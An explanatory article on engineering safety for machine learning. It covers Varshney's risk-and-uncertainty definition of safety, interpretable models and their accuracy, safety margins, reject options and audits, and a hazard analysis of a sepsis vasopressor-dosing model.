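# Engineering safety for machine learning: hazard analysis, mismatched detection and trustworthiness

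## What safety means for a system that learns

Safety engineering tries to prevent accidents. Safety engineers look for what could go wrong with a bridge, a boiler or an aircraft, change the design accordingly, and add a safety margin for failures they did not think of. In machine learning, a computer makes software by fitting a mathematical function to examples, instead of a programmer writing out the rules. Lenders use such functions to judge loan applications, doctors to support diagnoses, and carmakers to recognise what is on the road. Since about 2016, some researchers have argued that people who build these systems should work more like safety engineers. They have also borrowed mismatched detection, a theory from signal processing that describes how a decision rule performs when its statistical assumptions are wrong.

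In an early paper, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM Research, observed that most industries have their own safety rules but hardly anyone has a definition of safety that would apply to a new field. A rule against lead paint in toys, for example, doesn't help someone building a loan model. He therefore sought a definition abstract enough to apply to both.

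### Harm, hazard, risk and uncertainty

A harm is an unwanted outcome whose effect on people exceeds some threshold of severity. For a hospital that uses a model to read patients' blood results and warn of a dangerous infection, a death from an untreated infection is a harm, while a nurse's wasted minute is too minor to count. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Varshney gave a badly chosen film recommendation as an example of an outcome below the threshold. Society sets the threshold, but not very consistently. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year but only tens in commercial aviation.

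A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm if nobody controls it. Aviation regulators use the word similarly. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, reproduces a definition of a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident. In the hospital, a blood analyser that has drifted out of calibration is a hazard even on a day when no patient is harmed.

The infection model can raise a false alarm by warning about a patient who has no infection, or miss an infection by giving no warning about a patient who has one. The consequences of these two errors are rarely equally serious.

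In decision theory, risk is the expected loss from outcomes whose probabilities are known. If an untreated infection counts as a loss of 100 units on some agreed scale and a patient has a 2% chance of one, the risk is 2 units. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, including not knowing the probabilities themselves. Someone could in principle obtain that knowledge, though in practice this may be hopeless. Its usual counterpart is aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains in the roll of a die however well one knows the die. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, contrasts a bet at the roulette table, which is a decision under risk, with a choice between two dinner parties, which is a decision under uncertainty. Nobody knows the odds for a dinner party, and the guest may not even be able to list what could happen there.

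The training distribution is the probability distribution that produces the examples a model learns from, and the deployment distribution is the one that produces the cases it is used on. The two differ if, for example, the infection model was trained on adults on a surgical ward and is now used for children in an emergency department.

The Swedish philosopher Niklas Möller argued in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that a definition of safety must account for uncertainty as well as risk. Every risk figure for a real system is an estimate, so the obvious definition of safety, as the inverse of risk, leaves out how much the people making the estimate do not know. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) listed 24 principles that safety engineers use, drawn from the engineering literature, and found that important aspects of them make better sense when risk is separated from uncertainty.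 Varshney drew on this work to define safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes, which means reducing the harms that engineers expect and leaving less room for those they do not.

Not everyone defines safety as Varshney does. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) asked 518 people that question, mostly in North American construction, utilities and oil and gas, and found no consensus. The published definitions they collected range from "zero harm" to the preservation of positive value, and one defines safety as the antonym of risk, the definition Möller rejected. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey does not measure how common each view is. It does show that Varshney chose among competing definitions, and much of his argument follows from that choice.

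### What a learning algorithm minimises

The argument needs two formulas. Let $X$ stand for the features of a case (the blood results) and $Y$ for its true label (infected or not). A model is a function $h$ that turns features into a prediction, and a loss function $L$ puts a number on the difference between the prediction and the truth. If $p(x,y)$ is the joint probability density of features and labels, the risk of the model is its expected loss, which weights the loss on each possible case by how probable that case is:

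$$R(h) = \iint p(x,y)\, L\big(y, h(x)\big)\, dx\, dy$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R(h)$ is the error rate. This "risk" closely resembles the engineer's risk, but it averages a loss that the programmer chose, which need not reflect harm to anyone.

Nobody building a model knows $p(x,y)$. They have $m$ past cases with known labels, and they compute the average loss on those, the empirical risk:

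$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L\big(y_1, h(x_1)\big) + \dots + L\big(y_m, h(x_m)\big)}{m}$$

A model that is wrong about 10 of 1,000 past patients has an empirical risk of 0.01. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk from a class of candidates. Most of modern machine learning uses this method, and good theory supports it. As the number of past cases, $m$, grows, the empirical risk converges to the true risk for all the candidates at once, provided the class is not too rich. When $m$ is small, a flexible function can fit the past cases and fail on new ones, so practitioners restrict the class or penalise complexity, a refinement called structural risk minimisation.

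The theory assumes that past and future cases come independently from one and the same distribution, and what it promises is a good average.

### Why a low average loss is not safety

Risk minimisation lowers the probability of expected harms, and does so automatically, which most branches of engineering cannot do. Varshney accepts this but argues that risk minimisation covers only half of the definition of safety. He gives four reasons, some stronger than others.

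The training data may come from the wrong distribution. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model meant to predict which IBM employees would resign in the next six months. A few of its most predictive features picked out people who had joined when IBM bought their employers and whose contracts obliged them to stay for a fixed period. That pattern was real in the historical data but would not hold in future. The labels were also flawed, because the team had to treat everyone still on the payroll as a non-leaver, including people who were about to leave. A model that perfectly minimised the average loss on those data would have learned both errors. Statisticians can correct for a difference between the training and deployment distributions if they know what the difference is. Varshney worries about the case where they cannot know, which is epistemic uncertainty in the full sense of the term.

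The data can also come from the right distribution but contain almost nothing from some part of it. The IBM records might include one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else remotely similar. The model's prediction for this person comes from its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its class of functions (for example, that effects are linear or that similar cases have similar labels). A model can be worthless for the people in such a region without noticeably raising the average loss. If one case in a thousand falls there and the model gets every one wrong, the error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

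Then there is the number of cases a model will actually meet. The risk $R(h)$ is an average over an unlimited supply of cases, while a hospital may use its model on a few dozen patients. Suppose that the infection model has an error rate of exactly 1% and that its errors are independent. Over 100 patients one expects a single error. The chance of three or more is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} - 100(0.01)(0.99^{99}) - 4950(0.01^2)(0.99^{98}) \approx 1 - 0.366 - 0.370 - 0.185 = 0.079$$

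or about 8%. So roughly one hospital in twelve would see at least three times the error rate it expected, with nothing wrong with the model. Over a million cases the expected number of errors is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, and the observed rate will almost certainly lie between 0.97% and 1.03%. An operator with a million cases can plan on the average, and the small hospital can't.

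Varshney counts this among the epistemic uncertainties, which looks wrong by his own definitions. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown, but in the example they are all known, and the 8% was calculated from them. More research into the model would not change it. This is ordinary sampling variation, like occasionally getting eight heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Varshney may have come to agree, since the lecture slides of Varshney (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, list the wrong distribution and the empty region under epistemic uncertainty but omit finite deployment. A later textbook chapter, *Safety*, published by Manning, defines safety as minimising both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Under that definition, finite deployment is a safety matter even if its uncertainty is not epistemic.

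Epistemic uncertainty arises when the 1% error rate is itself an estimate. Suppose the developers tested the model on 100 patients and saw one error. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate then runs from nearly zero to about 5.4%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of three or more errors among the next 100 patients is about 88%, against 8% if it is 1%. Not knowing the rate matters far more here than random variation, and a bigger test would reduce that uncertainty but not the random variation.

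Varshney's remaining reason concerns the loss function, which compares a prediction with a label and ignores whom an error affects. He gave the Carnegie Council audience the example of a spam filter that discards an urgent message from one's boss. A standard loss function scores that error the same as discarding a newsletter. The same problem arises with misses and false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 patients have an infection, a model that never warns anybody makes 10 errors, a rate of 1%. A second model that catches 9 of the 10 and raises 40 false alarms makes 41 errors, a rate of 4.1%. If a miss counts as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the first model does 1,000 units of harm and the second does 140, even though the first has the lower error rate.

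People may also disagree about which outcomes are bad. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on loans for solar panels in rural India, where the applicant wants approval regardless, the lender wants to approve only those who will repay, and society wants the system not to discriminate. The usual loss function reflects the lender's interest. The available features included the applicant's surname, which strongly indicates religion and caste in that region. Using it raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the results less fair.

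This objection to risk minimisation is valid but weaker than the others, because a developer can choose to minimise a better loss, one that depends on the features as well as the label. Varshney more or less recommends this in his talk, where he hopes that practitioners can encode society's values in the loss function. The difficulty is working out what the losses should be. Surgical robots have too many possible outcomes to list, let alone to assign a loss to each, and Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest estimating severity from past accidents. They drew on 14 years of adverse-event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Only the other two reasons, the wrong distribution and the empty region, fall outside risk minimisation.

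### Whether probability can express all uncertainty

The definition depends on a distinction between risk and epistemic uncertainty that Bayesian statisticians tend to reject. For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, and one can have a degree of belief about anything, including an error rate. Someone who thinks the infection model's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% expects an error rate of 3%. Multiplying that rate by the harm an error causes gives a risk like any other, so on this view epistemic uncertainty doesn't need a separate category.

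Varshney mentions the objection wherever he gives the definition, but never really answers it. In the papers he follows Möller in keeping the distinction, and in the talk he asks the audience to accept it for now.

Hansson argues that known probabilities hardly exist outside textbook cases such as dice, coins and roulette wheels, so treating a real decision as one under risk simplifies it. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, money that could save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and he finds it hard to see how a calculation could include the chance of its own error.

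A Bayesian can reply that probabilities can justify buying lifeboats too. Suppose the analysts put the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the ship has a one-in-a-hundred chance of going down. The combined probability is about one in a hundred thousand, ten thousand times what the analysts reported, and the cost per life saved by lifeboats falls by the same factor. But no record of past voyages supports the one-in-a-thousand figure, and the whole recommendation depends on it. Hansson gives a more technical example of the same problem. Test data on a building material often fit two standard probability curves equally well. The curves are similar for ordinary specimens but can differ enormously for the very weakest, which are the ones a builder has to worry about.

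I think the philosophical disagreement is a draw, in the sense that both sides can describe every case but neither can supply the missing data.

Varshney's case against risk minimisation holds whether Hansson or the Bayesian is right, because empirical risk minimisation averages only over the training data, while a careful Bayesian averages over everything that might be true. *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* (2024) makes a related complaint that developers often ignore missing knowledge or assume it away, and end up with a single middle-of-the-road model. A Bayesian who took seriously the possibility that the training data come from the wrong distribution, or leave some regions empty, would object to this practice as much as Hansson would.

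### Where Varshney held that safety does not apply

In 2016 Varshney sorted machine learning applications into two types, and he thought only the first needed the methods of safety engineering. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where safety comes first. Type B includes choosing news stories for a web portal, compressing streaming video and transcribing speech, where he thought developers could focus on risk minimisation alone.

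Varshney had two reasons for this. Errors in the high-stakes applications can seriously harm people, while a badly compressed video is only a nuisance. The high-stakes applications also have more epistemic uncertainty, because their developers often doubt whether the training data are representative and the models make few predictions. A web portal, by contrast, has billions of clicks to learn from and can constantly run experiments on its users. Varshney finds that serious harm and high uncertainty go together, though he admits there was no reason to expect this in advance.

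The longer paper with Alemzadeh, published in the journal *Big Data* in 2017, sorts applications into three groups. The first, decision sciences, covers decisions about loans, parole and medical treatment. The second, cyber-physical systems, combines software with machinery, as in surgical robots and self-driving cars. In these systems the possible harm is severe and the uncertainty is high. For example, the training data for a surgical robot often show skilled surgeons doing elementary exercises, which differ greatly from an operation that is going badly. The third group, data products, includes advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider the objection that an algorithm might show someone an advertisement for a worse-paid job and so leave that person worse off years later, but they do not regard "such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence"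 as a safety issue.

This exclusion is hard to derive from the definition of harm, which covers any unwanted outcome whose severity exceeds a threshold and sets no time limit. The word "immediate" appears only when the paper discusses machine learning. Immediacy also doesn't separate the groups cleanly, because much of the damage from a refused loan is slow and uncertain, yet the paper counts loans as a safety matter.

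Large scale is not much reassurance either. A company can learn a great deal about its average user from billions of clicks but may learn very little about an unusual one, which is the empty-region problem again. If a consumer product has 100 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them, it harms 100 people. An experiment that compares average clicks would not find them, because they are so few and because clicks do not measure harm.

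Chatbots make the division even harder to apply. A person can ask the same one for a film to watch and for the safe dose of a medicine, so the product has no single application to classify. Varshney's two grounds for exempting products, severity and uncertainty, still make sense if a developer applies them to each use, but the list of exempt products has held up less well.

### Safety as part of trust

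In later work Varshney made safety one part of a larger subject, trustworthiness. An article by Varshney (2019) complained that the celebrated results of machine learning hold only in the average case, whereas people need to trust a system in all cases. Varshney (2020), in *On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning*, divided trust into basic accuracy, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose. His slides of 2022 set these beside a list of what makes people trustworthy, which he credits to Mishra:

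| Attribute of a trustworthy system | What Varshney's 2022 slides put under it | Mishra's counterpart in people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic accuracy | Accuracy | Competent |
| Reliability | Robustness to changed distributions and to attack; fairness | Reliable |
| Human interaction | Explainability, communication of uncertainty, transparency, value alignment | Open |
| Aligned purpose | Social good, empowering people | Concerned |

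He defines safe machine learning as machine learning that is both accurate and reliable. This closely matches the earlier definition, because accuracy corresponds to low risk and reliability corresponds mainly to robustness against epistemic uncertainty.

In 2016 a loss function that ignored harm to people was a safety problem, but in the 2020 scheme the question of whose harm counts seems to belong largely to value alignment and purpose, outside safety. A lender's model could then be accurate, reliable and safe by a measure of success that its applicants would reject. Fairness is the exception, since Varshney puts it under reliability. He had argued in the 2019 article that biased training data come from the wrong distribution, because they record how employers and judges have behaved, and the developer wants a model fit for a world in which they behave better. Unfairness is then a mismatch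 between the distribution a model learned from and the one it ought to serve, as is a shift in the data or deliberate poisoning of them.

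## Four engineering strategies and their machine-learning counterparts

Möller and Hansson sorted their 24 principles into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney proposed a machine-learning counterpart for each group in 2016, and Varshney and Alemzadeh worked the counterparts out in more detail. They wanted methods that reduce epistemic uncertainty. Some counterparts resemble the engineering originals much more closely than others.

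### Inherently safe design

Inherently safe design means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship full of hydrogen can burn. Its designers could control that hazard by adding equipment to stop the gas igniting, or they could remove it by using helium, which doesn't burn.

For Varshney and Alemzadeh, the hazard in a learned model is a pattern in the training data that will not hold in use or that leads to harmful decisions. A flexible model such as a deep neural network will use any pattern that lowers its training loss, and its developers can't easily tell that it has done so. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest using models that people can read and leaving out features that have no causal relation to the outcome.

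The IBM team that predicted resignations insisted on a readable model. They used C5.0, a program that builds a decision tree (a series of questions about a case, each answer leading to the next question) and can rewrite it as if-then rules. Being able to read the model let them discover the temporary pattern that the acquisition contracts had left in the data. A neural network could have used the same pattern without giving the team much reason to suspect it.

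Varshney's 2022 slides contain an even simpler model, for home-equity credit, which won a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. It counts an applicant as a good risk under either of two rules. The first requires at least 23 accounts in good standing, an external risk score of at least 70, and revolving debt of no more than 63% of the credit limit. The second applies to applicants with 22 accounts or fewer, who need a score of at least 76 but may owe up to 78%. A loan officer can read these rules in a few seconds and ask why people with fewer accounts may carry more debt, which nobody would have known to ask about a black box. There may be a good reason for the difference.

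Choosing causal features is harder. The argument for them is that a causal relationship is more likely than a mere correlation to hold when circumstances change. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that look for a set of features such that the outcome, given those features, has the same distribution in every domain the developer has data from. At IBM, people who had joined through an acquisition stayed because of the contract rather than the acquisition itself, so a feature that recorded whether the contract was still in force would probably have kept working after it expired. Causes also mattered because IBM wanted to act on the predictions, and a pay rise only retains somebody who would otherwise have left over pay.

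By assumption, the data don't include the new circumstances. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that a developer with no data from the new domain has to assume that some statistical relation carries over to it. Assuming that a causal relation will carry over is sensible, but the assumption could still be wrong.

The analogy with helium is also weaker for interpretability than Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest. Helium removes the fire hazard even if nobody inspects the airship, whereas a readable model only makes a bad pattern visible, and someone still has to notice it, recognise that it is bad and remove it. The IBM team could do this because they understood the contracts, but they might have missed a spurious rule that looked plausible. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design of this kind, and *Practical Solutions for Machine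 Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) concentrated on the other strategies because inherently safe AI seemed so distant.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

Many developers prefer to train a complex model and then explain its predictions with a separate method. SHAP, a popular one, divides each prediction among the features, so an applicant might learn that high debt lowered their score by 12 points and a long credit history raised it by 5. Varshney and Alemzadeh hold that this does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make predictions. The two can agree on ordinary cases but differ on an unusual one, where the explanation looks harmless and the prediction is badly wrong.

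Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to measure how much an explanation leaves out. They turned SHAP's output into one curve per feature and used the sum of the curves as a predictor. They tested this with four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets and scored the results by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, an interpretable model that adds up one fitted curve per feature reached 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a developer can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what the interpretable model would have revealed. They add that this does not settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit and contest a decision.

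This is a reasonable objection to the idea that explanations after the fact are worthless, but it doesn't answer Varshney and Alemzadeh's point. An explanation can predict the outcome about as well as the black box does without reliably predicting what the black box will do. The SHAP curves reproduced about 82% of the variance in the black boxes' predictions, even after Selbæk and Hammer refitted a weight for each curve. Part of the shortfall comes from averaging, since SHAP's shares for any single case do add up to the prediction for that case, but they guarantee nothing about the next case. Selbæk and Hammer also dropped a dataset on which another explanation method, partial dependence, had failed so badly for one model that it dominated the averages. They disclose this and have a fair reason for it in a study of average performance, but that dataset would have been the interesting one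 for safety.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Varshney and Alemzadeh accepted that readable models might lose some accuracy on standard measures, but thought the gain in safety was worth it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, called it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. She said that a smooth trade-off between the two is atypical when the features are meaningful. By contrast, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, says that accuracy generally falls as explainability rises.

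Small comparisons tend to support Rudin. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews one study in which interpretable models lost only a little accuracy on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, and another, on public policy, that found no direct trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. In its developers' tests, *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched every baseline black box on two datasets and fell slightly short of the best on a third. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking in classification, so a developer may have to try several. Methods designed to produce very compact models also took much longer to train.

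In a larger comparison, *TabAbax* (2026) gives results for 99 methods on 51 datasets from the benchmark that *TabArena* (2025) introduced for data in tables. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A random forest with default settings gets 1,000 points, and the difference between two ratings determines the chance that one method beats the other (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The last column below gives the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce the error.

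| Method | Kind of model | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Network pretrained on many tables | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | Large collection of trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned and combined | Sum of readable curves | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default | Large collection of trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum of features | 949 | 34.6% |

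The usual Elo formula implies that CatBoost would beat the explainable boosting machine about 70% of the time and Kumo-Tabular would do so about 98% of the time, though the margins are more modest than these rates suggest. The interpretable model performs only a little worse than CatBoost, a typical strong black box when Rudin was writing, and comfortably beats a default random forest. It trails the newest pretrained networks by considerably more. Rudin's claim was therefore a good approximation in 2018 but has become harder to defend for tables of this kind, because the black boxes have improved.

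These figures leave out the benefit that Varshney and Alemzadeh wanted. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators checked the datasets by hand to reduce leaked answers, wrong labels and duplicates, which are the faults a readable model helps people find. The benchmark also tests a method on cases from the same dataset it learned from, so a pattern like IBM's contracts would count toward its accuracy.

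### Bounding how far a model can stray

Varshney later worked with colleagues at IBM on a method that replaces some of the human inspection with a calculation. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a new model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that people already trust, such as an established credit score or a medical device that a regulator has approved. They choose a measure of disagreement $D$ and a certification set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains every input that the model might conceivably meet, however unlikely. A body temperature of 27°C belongs in it. The maximum deviation is the largest disagreement anywhere in that set:

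$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

For decision trees the calculation is simple. Suppose a trusted tree gives patients a 10% chance of infection if their temperature is below 38°C and 50% otherwise, while a new tree gives 20% if their white cell count is below some limit and 70% otherwise. Together the two trees divide patients into four groups, in which they disagree by 10, 60, 30 and 20 percentage points. The maximum is 60 points, for patients with a high white cell count and no fever. Bigger trees need more comparisons, but never more than the number of leaves in one tree multiplied by the number in the other.

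A model that adds up one curve per feature is also easy to check. If the features can vary independently, the largest possible total is the sum of the curves' maximums, so a computer can find it by searching one feature at a time. Letting features vary independently allows some unrealistic combinations, such as a young child with a mortgage. Wei and colleagues can exclude many of these by restricting the certification set to inputs within some distance of real cases.

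Wei and colleagues applied the method to data on incomes and mortgages. On the income data, they found an odd dip in an explainable boosting machine, which gave people unusually low scores if they reported capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably an artefact. In the mortgage example, the new model favoured some applicants with debt payments above 52% of their income because they had asked for preapproval, while the trusted tree gave them a low chance of approval. The trusted tree also gave a large and varied group the same 65% chance, while the new model sensibly gave a lower chance to those with low incomes and high debts. A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, and the reference model may be the one at fault. The mortgage scenario was simplified, and Wei and colleagues supplied the expert judgements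 themselves.

Random forests are much harder to check exactly, because hundreds of trees can overlap in an enormous number of ways. Wei and colleagues' search gives upper and lower bounds and can be stopped at any time. On the income data, the upper bound fell as the forest grew, perhaps because averaging over more trees makes the model smoother. This somewhat weakens the case for interpretable models, since a forest's behaviour can be bounded even though the forest is not readable. Wei and colleagues had no method tailored to neural networks. One can query a network at many points and keep the worst disagreement found, but without strong assumptions about the network's smoothness, there may be a worse one between those points.

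### Safety reserves

A cable designed to carry 2 tonnes that breaks at 10 tonnes has a safety factor of 5 (the ratio of the two loads) and a safety margin of 8 tonnes (the difference between them).

Varshney and Alemzadeh carry both over to machine learning. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the developer does not know about the conditions of use, such as how common infections will be or how many of the training labels are wrong. $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of model $h$ under condition $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk that any model could have achieved by a developer who knew $\theta$ in advance. The developer then chooses a model that keeps one of these quantities small:

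$$\max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\theta} \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

The choice between them matters. Suppose a hospital might use its infection model either on a surgical ward, where the best possible error rate is 1%, or in an emergency department, where it is 10%.

| | Best achievable | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on the ward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
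| Risk in the emergency department | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Worst ratio | | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Worst difference | | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The ratio favours model B, but the difference favours model A. For every 1,000 patients in each setting, A makes 10 avoidable errors on the ward and 10 in the emergency department, while B makes 2 on the ward and 30 in the emergency department. If each error does about the same harm, the difference is the better guide, because it counts avoidable errors. By the ratio, doubling a tiny risk is worse than increasing a large one by 30%. The ratio is also undefined if a perfect model is possible under some condition, because the denominator is then zero.

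A hospital that knew what proportion of its patients would be on the ward would not need either formula. It could calculate the expected number of errors, and would find that B makes fewer if that proportion is above about 71%. Choosing by the worst case is for hospitals that don't know the proportion. Statisticians call rules of this general kind minimax.

The cable's reserve is spare strength, which helps against any extra load, including one the designer never imagined. By contrast, the learning formulas measure how far a model falls short of the best one, and only over the conditions the developer thought to include in $\theta$. A hospital that lists only the ward and the emergency department has no reserve against a new strain of bacteria. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* defines the margin as the gap between a model's performance in training and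 in operation, but that is also a shortfall, and nobody can measure it before the car is on the road. An example in Varshney's slides is much closer to the cable's spare strength. If software estimates the size of a crowd and how uncertain that estimate is, the organisers can stop admitting people well before the venue is full.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also propose a reserve between groups of people. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the study of discrimination, requires that the rate at which one group gets a favourable outcome be at least 80% of the rate for the best-treated group. They turn it upside down and limit the risk of harm to a protected group, $R_p$, relative to the risk for everyone else, $R_u$:

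$$\frac{R_p}{R_u} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

Both risks have to be averages per person. The formula in the paper doesn't divide by group size, so it compares total harm and can miss a very high risk to members of a small group. If the protected group makes up 10% of the population and its members face five times the risk of anyone else, the ratio of the totals is 0.5 to 0.9, or about 0.56, and the model passes.

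Even after this correction, the limit on harm differs from the original rule. Suppose a lender approves 90% of one group and 72% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if the harm is a refusal, the groups face risks of 10% and 28%, a ratio of 2.8, which exceeds the limit of 5/4. With approval rates of 10% and 7%, the lender fails the four-fifths rule, but the refusal rates of 90% and 93% are well within the limit. The developer has to decide which outcome to count before applying the limit. The limit also does not prevent a model from harming both groups equally badly.

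### Safe fail

Engineers design some systems to remain safe when they fail. A train with a dead man's switch stops if the driver lets go of the handle, and fuses and safety valves work on the same principle. The usual counterpart in machine learning is the reject option, where a model declines to predict and passes the case to a person. The IBM team similarly sent rare cases, such as the long-unpromoted employee in Australia, for manual inspection.

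A train is safe when it stands still, but a patient whom the model declines to assess may still have an infection, so the safety of declining depends on the doctor who takes over. There is not always time for a person to take over, and Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that when decisions take milliseconds, only something like the dead man's switch can work. The self-driving systems they describe change to a backup system or return control to the driver, who may not be ready for it.

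### Procedural safeguards

Engineers also rely on measures outside the machine, such as audits, operator training, certificates and warning signs. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose two that are specific to machine learning. One is to design the software so that it guides and warns its users, because non-specialists often choose the training data and set up the tests, and can easily make mistakes. The other is to make both the code and the data open, so that anybody can examine them for hazards. They include the data because a model's behaviour depends on it at least as much as on the code. Varshney's slides add FactSheets, in which the supplier of an AI service declares how the service was built and tested.

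An auditor of a learned model often has no equivalent of a boiler's rated pressure limit to check against, and the developer may retrain the model after the audit, whereas a boiler changes little from month to month. Another weakness of a FactSheet is that the supplier writes it. Commercial interests also limit openness, since many companies regard their data as their most valuable asset.

Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that openness allows people to find faults, but they don't measure how often anyone does. TabArena's curators had to screen for leaked answers, wrong labels and duplicates because such faults are common in public data repositories. Openness let them check the data, but evidently had not ensured that anyone corrected it earlier.

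Selbæk and Hammer found faults of this kind in their own work. The standard open-source software for LIME, another explanation method, stores its results under two labels, one with the signs reversed. Choosing the obvious label reversed every explanation. They noticed this during development and now guard against it by running the software on a model whose correct explanation they know. They also found that several sentences in their manuscript still contained numbers from an old run after they had updated the adjacent tables. They had missed this when checking by hand, so they had the computer insert every number in the text.

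Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether common measures of explanation quality can detect a fault, by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each measure gave the original a better score. This is probably the right way to test an audit as well, because the tester knows which faults are present. Of the five established measures, faithfulness correlation scored the original better 98% of the time and max-sensitivity 96%. Infidelity worked well when the damage was heavy random noise, but when they shuffled the values within an explanation, it scored the original better only 35% of the time. Complexity and sparseness, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, were right only about a third of the time overall, which is worse than chance. A supplier could honestly report a good sparseness score in its documentation, and an auditor who took it as evidence of a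 faithful explanation would be misled more often than not.

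## Designing a sepsis dosing model from its hazards

Developers who use safety margins, readable models and audits still need a way to work out which hazards to look for. In other industries, engineers find hazards by examining a design piece by piece before anyone uses it. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) did this for a model that recommends drug doses, then changed the model in response to what they found. They call the approach safety-driven design.

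Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs don't get enough blood. Doctors give intravenous fluids to raise the pressure and, if those aren't enough, vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Patients who need vasopressors are in septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, so researchers have tried to learn it from past cases.

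### Looking for hazards in the workflow

Before turning to the model, Jia and colleagues charted every hospital activity from screening a patient for sepsis to giving the drugs. A doctor first chooses doses alone, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, which nurses carry out. Most medical advisory systems instead show their recommendation straight away. Recording the doctor's initial choice lets researchers later measure how much the model influences doctors' decisions, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

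The team searched the chart for hazards with SHARD (software hazard analysis and resolution in design), an adaptation of HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis). Chemical engineers developed HAZOP to study what flows through the pipes of a plant. For each flow, a HAZOP team goes through a list of guidewords, each naming a type of deviation from the design, and asks what would happen if that deviation occurred. In SHARD the flows are information, and the guidewords are omission, commission (something happens that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, adds that the team must judge whether each deviation could occur. If it could, and would be dangerous, they look for ways to make it less likely or to limit its effects.

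Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers applied the guidewords to the delivery of vasopressors and found six hazards:

- Omission: the patient gets no vasopressor.
- Commission: the patient gets a vasopressor they don't need.
- Incorrect: the patient gets the wrong vasopressor.
- Incorrect: the patient gets the wrong dose.
- Incorrect: the dose changes suddenly from one administration to the next.
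- Late: the vasopressor is delayed.

The team skipped the guideword "early" because researchers are still studying whether patients benefit from getting vasopressors sooner. A guideword only prompts a question, and the team has to know enough medicine to answer it.

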